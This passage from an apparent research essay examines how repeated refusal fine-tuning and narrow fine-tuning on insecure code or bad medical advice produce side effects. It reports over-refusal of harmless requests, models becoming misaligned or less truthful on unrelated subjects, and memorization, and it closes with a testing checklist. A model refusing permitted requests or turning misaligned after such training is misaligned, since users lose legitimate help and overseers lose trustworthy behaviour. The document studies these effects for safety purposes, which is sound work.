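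Refusal training also pushes the in-domain rate close to 100 percent, where small changes in the rate become large changes on the probit scale. If a model refuses 254 of 256 harmful test requests, the invented line from before predicts that it will refuse 82 percent of harmless requests. If it refuses all 256, the line predicts 89 percent. Two answers that could easily change by chance therefore move the prediction by 7 points. A harder set of harmful requests, on which the model still fails fairly often, would give a steadier estimate.

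Mukherjee and colleagues varied the number of epochs only from one to three, and only in the largest model. A linear relationship that holds for three epochs might not hold for ten epochs on 1,000 refusals.

### Why early stopping can still work

In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs on insecure code, models had learned 93 percent of the task on average before they misbehaved on other subjects. This suggests that stopping early can reduce side effects without giving up much of what the model learns, which we wouldn't expect if side effects grew in proportion to learning.

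The two results are compatible if the line has a low intercept. With an invented slope of 1 and intercept of −2.5, the rates would be:

| In-domain rate | Predicted rate elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 84% | 7% |
| 93% | 15% |
| 98% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 72% |

A developer who stopped training at 84 percent instead of 98 would lose a seventh of the trained behaviour and avoid four fifths of the side effect. Every point is on one line, but the model would appear to have learned the task first and generalized later. Bad medical advice is closer in subject to the test questions, so its line may have a higher intercept. That would explain why models trained on it misbehaved much earlier in training. This is a conjecture, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not train on insecure code, and Schreiber and Goldstein measured average scores instead of the share of bad answers.

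The table also suggests why performance on the trained task is a poor warning of side effects. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe copy had already learned 100 percent of the coding task, and later copies misbehaved. Once the task score reaches its maximum, it can't rise any further, though the side effects may be growing fastest at that point.

One trial run is weak evidence about the next, even with the same model. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether models trained on insecure code became less truthful. In 11 of the 13 affected runs, stopping early could prevent this while keeping 99 percent of the coding skill on average. In the other two, truthfulness fell almost from the start. In one of those two, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned only 5.9 percent of the task at the last save before its truthfulness fell. In another run with a different random seed, the same model had learned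 the whole task by that point.

A copy that passes the tests may still have changed in ways the tests don't detect. On prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, an early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. An early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1, however, did no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code.

A model's size and its initial alignment score gave some indication, before training began, of how much its alignment would worsen. Larger models became more misaligned after training on insecure code (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models) and on bad medical advice (0.90). The correlation for code came mostly from models with more than 200 billion parameters. Models with better initial alignment scores also lost more (a correlation of magnitude 0.60), but their scores had more room to drop. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that this second pattern may reflect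 a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

### Does full memorization mean harm or completion?

A developer can track how well the model has memorized the training set, but two studies differ on what full memorization signals. In Hernandez and colleagues' pretraining runs, the damage was worst where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, and they proposed using this as a practical way to diagnose harm. Kopiczko and colleagues found that the gains from repeating reasoning examples levelled off at full memorization, and they recommend stopping there.

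Kopiczko and colleagues tracked token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training answers that match the model's most probable choice. The table shows it alongside the models' average test scores for runs with the same number of updates.

| Epochs | Olmo3-7B, token accuracy | Olmo3-7B, test score | Qwen3-4B, token accuracy | Qwen3-4B, test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
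| 8 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 99.9% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 100% | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 100% | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

The rule works for Olmo3-7B. Qwen3-4B did best at 96 percent token accuracy, so a developer who waited for 100 percent would have trained it too long. The larger Qwen3-8B peaked at 97.7 percent. Both Qwen models then went on getting worse while token accuracy stayed at 100 percent and gave no sign of it. (Their training sets were also shrinking.)

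Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they measured. Hernandez and colleagues measured loss on fresh text. In the reasoning study, loss on fresh examples also rose substantially with more epochs, so by that measure those models got worse too. The models still scored higher because they finished more of their answers, which the loss did not capture.

The two signals also mark different stages of memorization. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.6 can have 100 percent token accuracy and still have a loss of 0.74 bits per token. Loss gets close to zero later, after further training makes the model almost certain of every correct token.

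The starting points differed as well, since the pretraining runs began from random weights, while the reasoning models mainly needed a habit of finishing.

The pretraining result may also be unusual. It is a case of double descent, where a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows or trains longer. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, possibly because methods such as early stopping prevent it. Hernandez and colleagues produced it by deliberately repeating a fixed share of the data.

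A model that has fully memorized its training set therefore has little left to learn from it. Whether that is good or bad depends on what the set taught. High token accuracy could mean even less for refusals, because stock phrases are easy to predict. A model might reach 97 percent on refusals it has never seen because it knows how refusals are usually worded. Comparing its accuracy on the training refusals with its accuracy on new ones would be more informative. A model that scores 99 percent on the training refusals and 97 percent on new ones has mostly learned the general form, while one that scores 99 and 80 percent has memorized a good deal of particular wording.

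### Scores for partial copying

A related signal is the presence of fragments of training text in the model's output. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) gave models the first 12 to 20 tokens of a stretch of training text and had them continue it. They counted the text as memorized if the model reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly. For an earlier warning, they used an n-gram score, which is the share of four-, five- and six-token sequences in the true continuation that also appear in the model's version, in any order.

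A continuation of 20 tokens contains 17 runs of four consecutive tokens, 16 of five and 15 of six, for a total of 48. If the model gets only the tenth token wrong, 33 of the 48 still match, so the score is 69 percent even though the text doesn't count as memorized.

Slack and Al Moubayed trained eight models, with 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters, for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 examples. In the epoch before a model memorized an example, that example usually had a higher score than examples the model never memorized. Much of the memorization happened in the first few epochs, often before the models reached their best performance on held-out data. Stopping training when the average score passed 20 percent reduced the share of memorized examples in Llama3-8B from 18 to 8 percent, but left task performance 8.7 percent short of the best result.

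The score predicts copying, but the study did not test whether models that copy more also over-refuse or forget more. The score would also need adjusting for refusals. If most of the 1,000 refusals contain "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", a model could pass the 20 percent threshold after learning only that sentence. Subtracting the score on refusals outside the training set would remove most of this effect.

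### Estimating which rule a model will learn

Prequential coding, which Marty and colleagues used to measure the length of a rule, offers a prediction before the main training run. As in Donoway and colleagues' measure, a sender transmits the answers one at a time, and both sides train on each before the next. The total number of bits is

L = Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a request, yᵢ is its answer, and pᵢ is the model trained only on the examples before it. Part of this total is unavoidable, because even the final model can't predict every answer perfectly. Marty and colleagues subtract the final model's loss on each example and treat what remains as the length of the rule. On a graph of loss against the number of examples, it is the area between the curve and its final level.

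Retraining after every example would take far too long, so in practice researchers retrain at a few sizes and use each model to encode the next block. Here is an invented case in which a model learns when to refuse, with a final loss of 0.05 bits per decision:

| Examples encoded | Examples the model has trained on | Loss per example | Bits above the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0 | 2 | 19.5 |
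| 11 to 100 | 10 | 1 | 85.5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 100 | 0.2 | 135 |
| Total | | | 240 |

To compare two rules, such as "refuse what sounds dangerous" and "refuse what is harmful", a developer would build a small dataset for each in which only that rule's cue predicts a refusal. The developer would use these datasets to measure the length of each rule, then add the extra bits the rule needs to encode the real training set. The model is expected to learn the rule with the lower total. Marty and colleagues found that this worked well for small image classifiers, but they did not try it on language models.

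The method can compare only the rules that a developer thinks to include. If the model learns to keep every reply short, a comparison between danger and harm won't detect it. The theory also counts distinct examples and ignores epochs. A developer could work around this by measuring the loss on each new block after one epoch of training and again after ten. If the loss is higher after ten, repetition has taught the model wording that doesn't carry over to other refusals. But the blocks all come from the same source, so this test wouldn't measure the effect on answers about recipes or tax law.

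### Spare capacity

On the first view, a model with more room to learn should lose less of what it already knows. Cheng's local redundancy is the closest thing to a test of this, and a researcher can estimate it from one pass through made-up data.

Contrary to the first view, networks with higher local redundancy forgot slightly more of the previous task in a long sequence of image tasks (correlation 0.13, or 0.24 by rank). Cheng explains that a network that can still change easily also overwrites old learning more easily. The size of the gradient on ordinary training data had an equally strong rank correlation with forgetting.

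Local redundancy did better at predicting which copy of a model would adapt best to new data. On a forecasting task, choosing the pretrained copy with the highest local redundancy gave an error of 0.1937 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.1952 for the usual choice. Choosing by a brief trial on the new task gave a still lower error of 0.1918. These networks had fewer than 6 million parameters, so nothing yet justifies using local redundancy to decide how many epochs a language model can train on refusals without side effects.

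### Checks for a repeated refusal set

These results support direct tests more than any single warning signal. For the 1,000 refusals, a reasonable order would be:

1. Before training, collect new harmful requests, harmless look-alikes, ordinary tasks, and open questions about subjects such as money or divorce, where a change in caution or tone would show. Test the starting model on all of them, and keep the same judge and instructions throughout.

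2. Run short trials on the actual refusal set with several learning rates, numbers of epochs and random seeds. Plot refusals of harmless requests against refusals of harmful ones on the probit scale. If the points form a line, it gives a rough price in over-refusal for each gain in safety.

3. In the main run, save and test copies several times during the first epoch and after each later one, because side effects can begin after only a few updates, as they did in DeepSeek-V3.1. Good results after one epoch don't guarantee good results after ten, since the misbehaviour that Ustaomeroglu and Qu had suppressed came back with further epochs. Their longer runs also held the learning rate constant, while their one-epoch runs reduced it to zero. A copy saved partway through a long run may therefore differ from a model trained for one epoch from the start.

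4. After each epoch, compare token accuracy on the training refusals with token accuracy on new ones. If the gap is widening and the model has stopped getting better at refusing new harmful requests, further epochs are probably teaching it only wording, and training can stop.

5. If every copy is either too unsafe or too quick to refuse, change the data before trying more training settings. Harmless requests matched to the harmful ones, and refusals that give specific reasons, have reduced over-refusal at similar levels of safety. Training only the later layers is worth a trial, with a check that the model still refuses unfamiliar kinds of harmful request.

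6. Test the chosen copy again with prompts that resemble the training data and with prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. Then fine-tune a spare copy briefly on ordinary instructions and repeat the tests, because the damage from repetition in Sheikh's experiments appeared only after later training.
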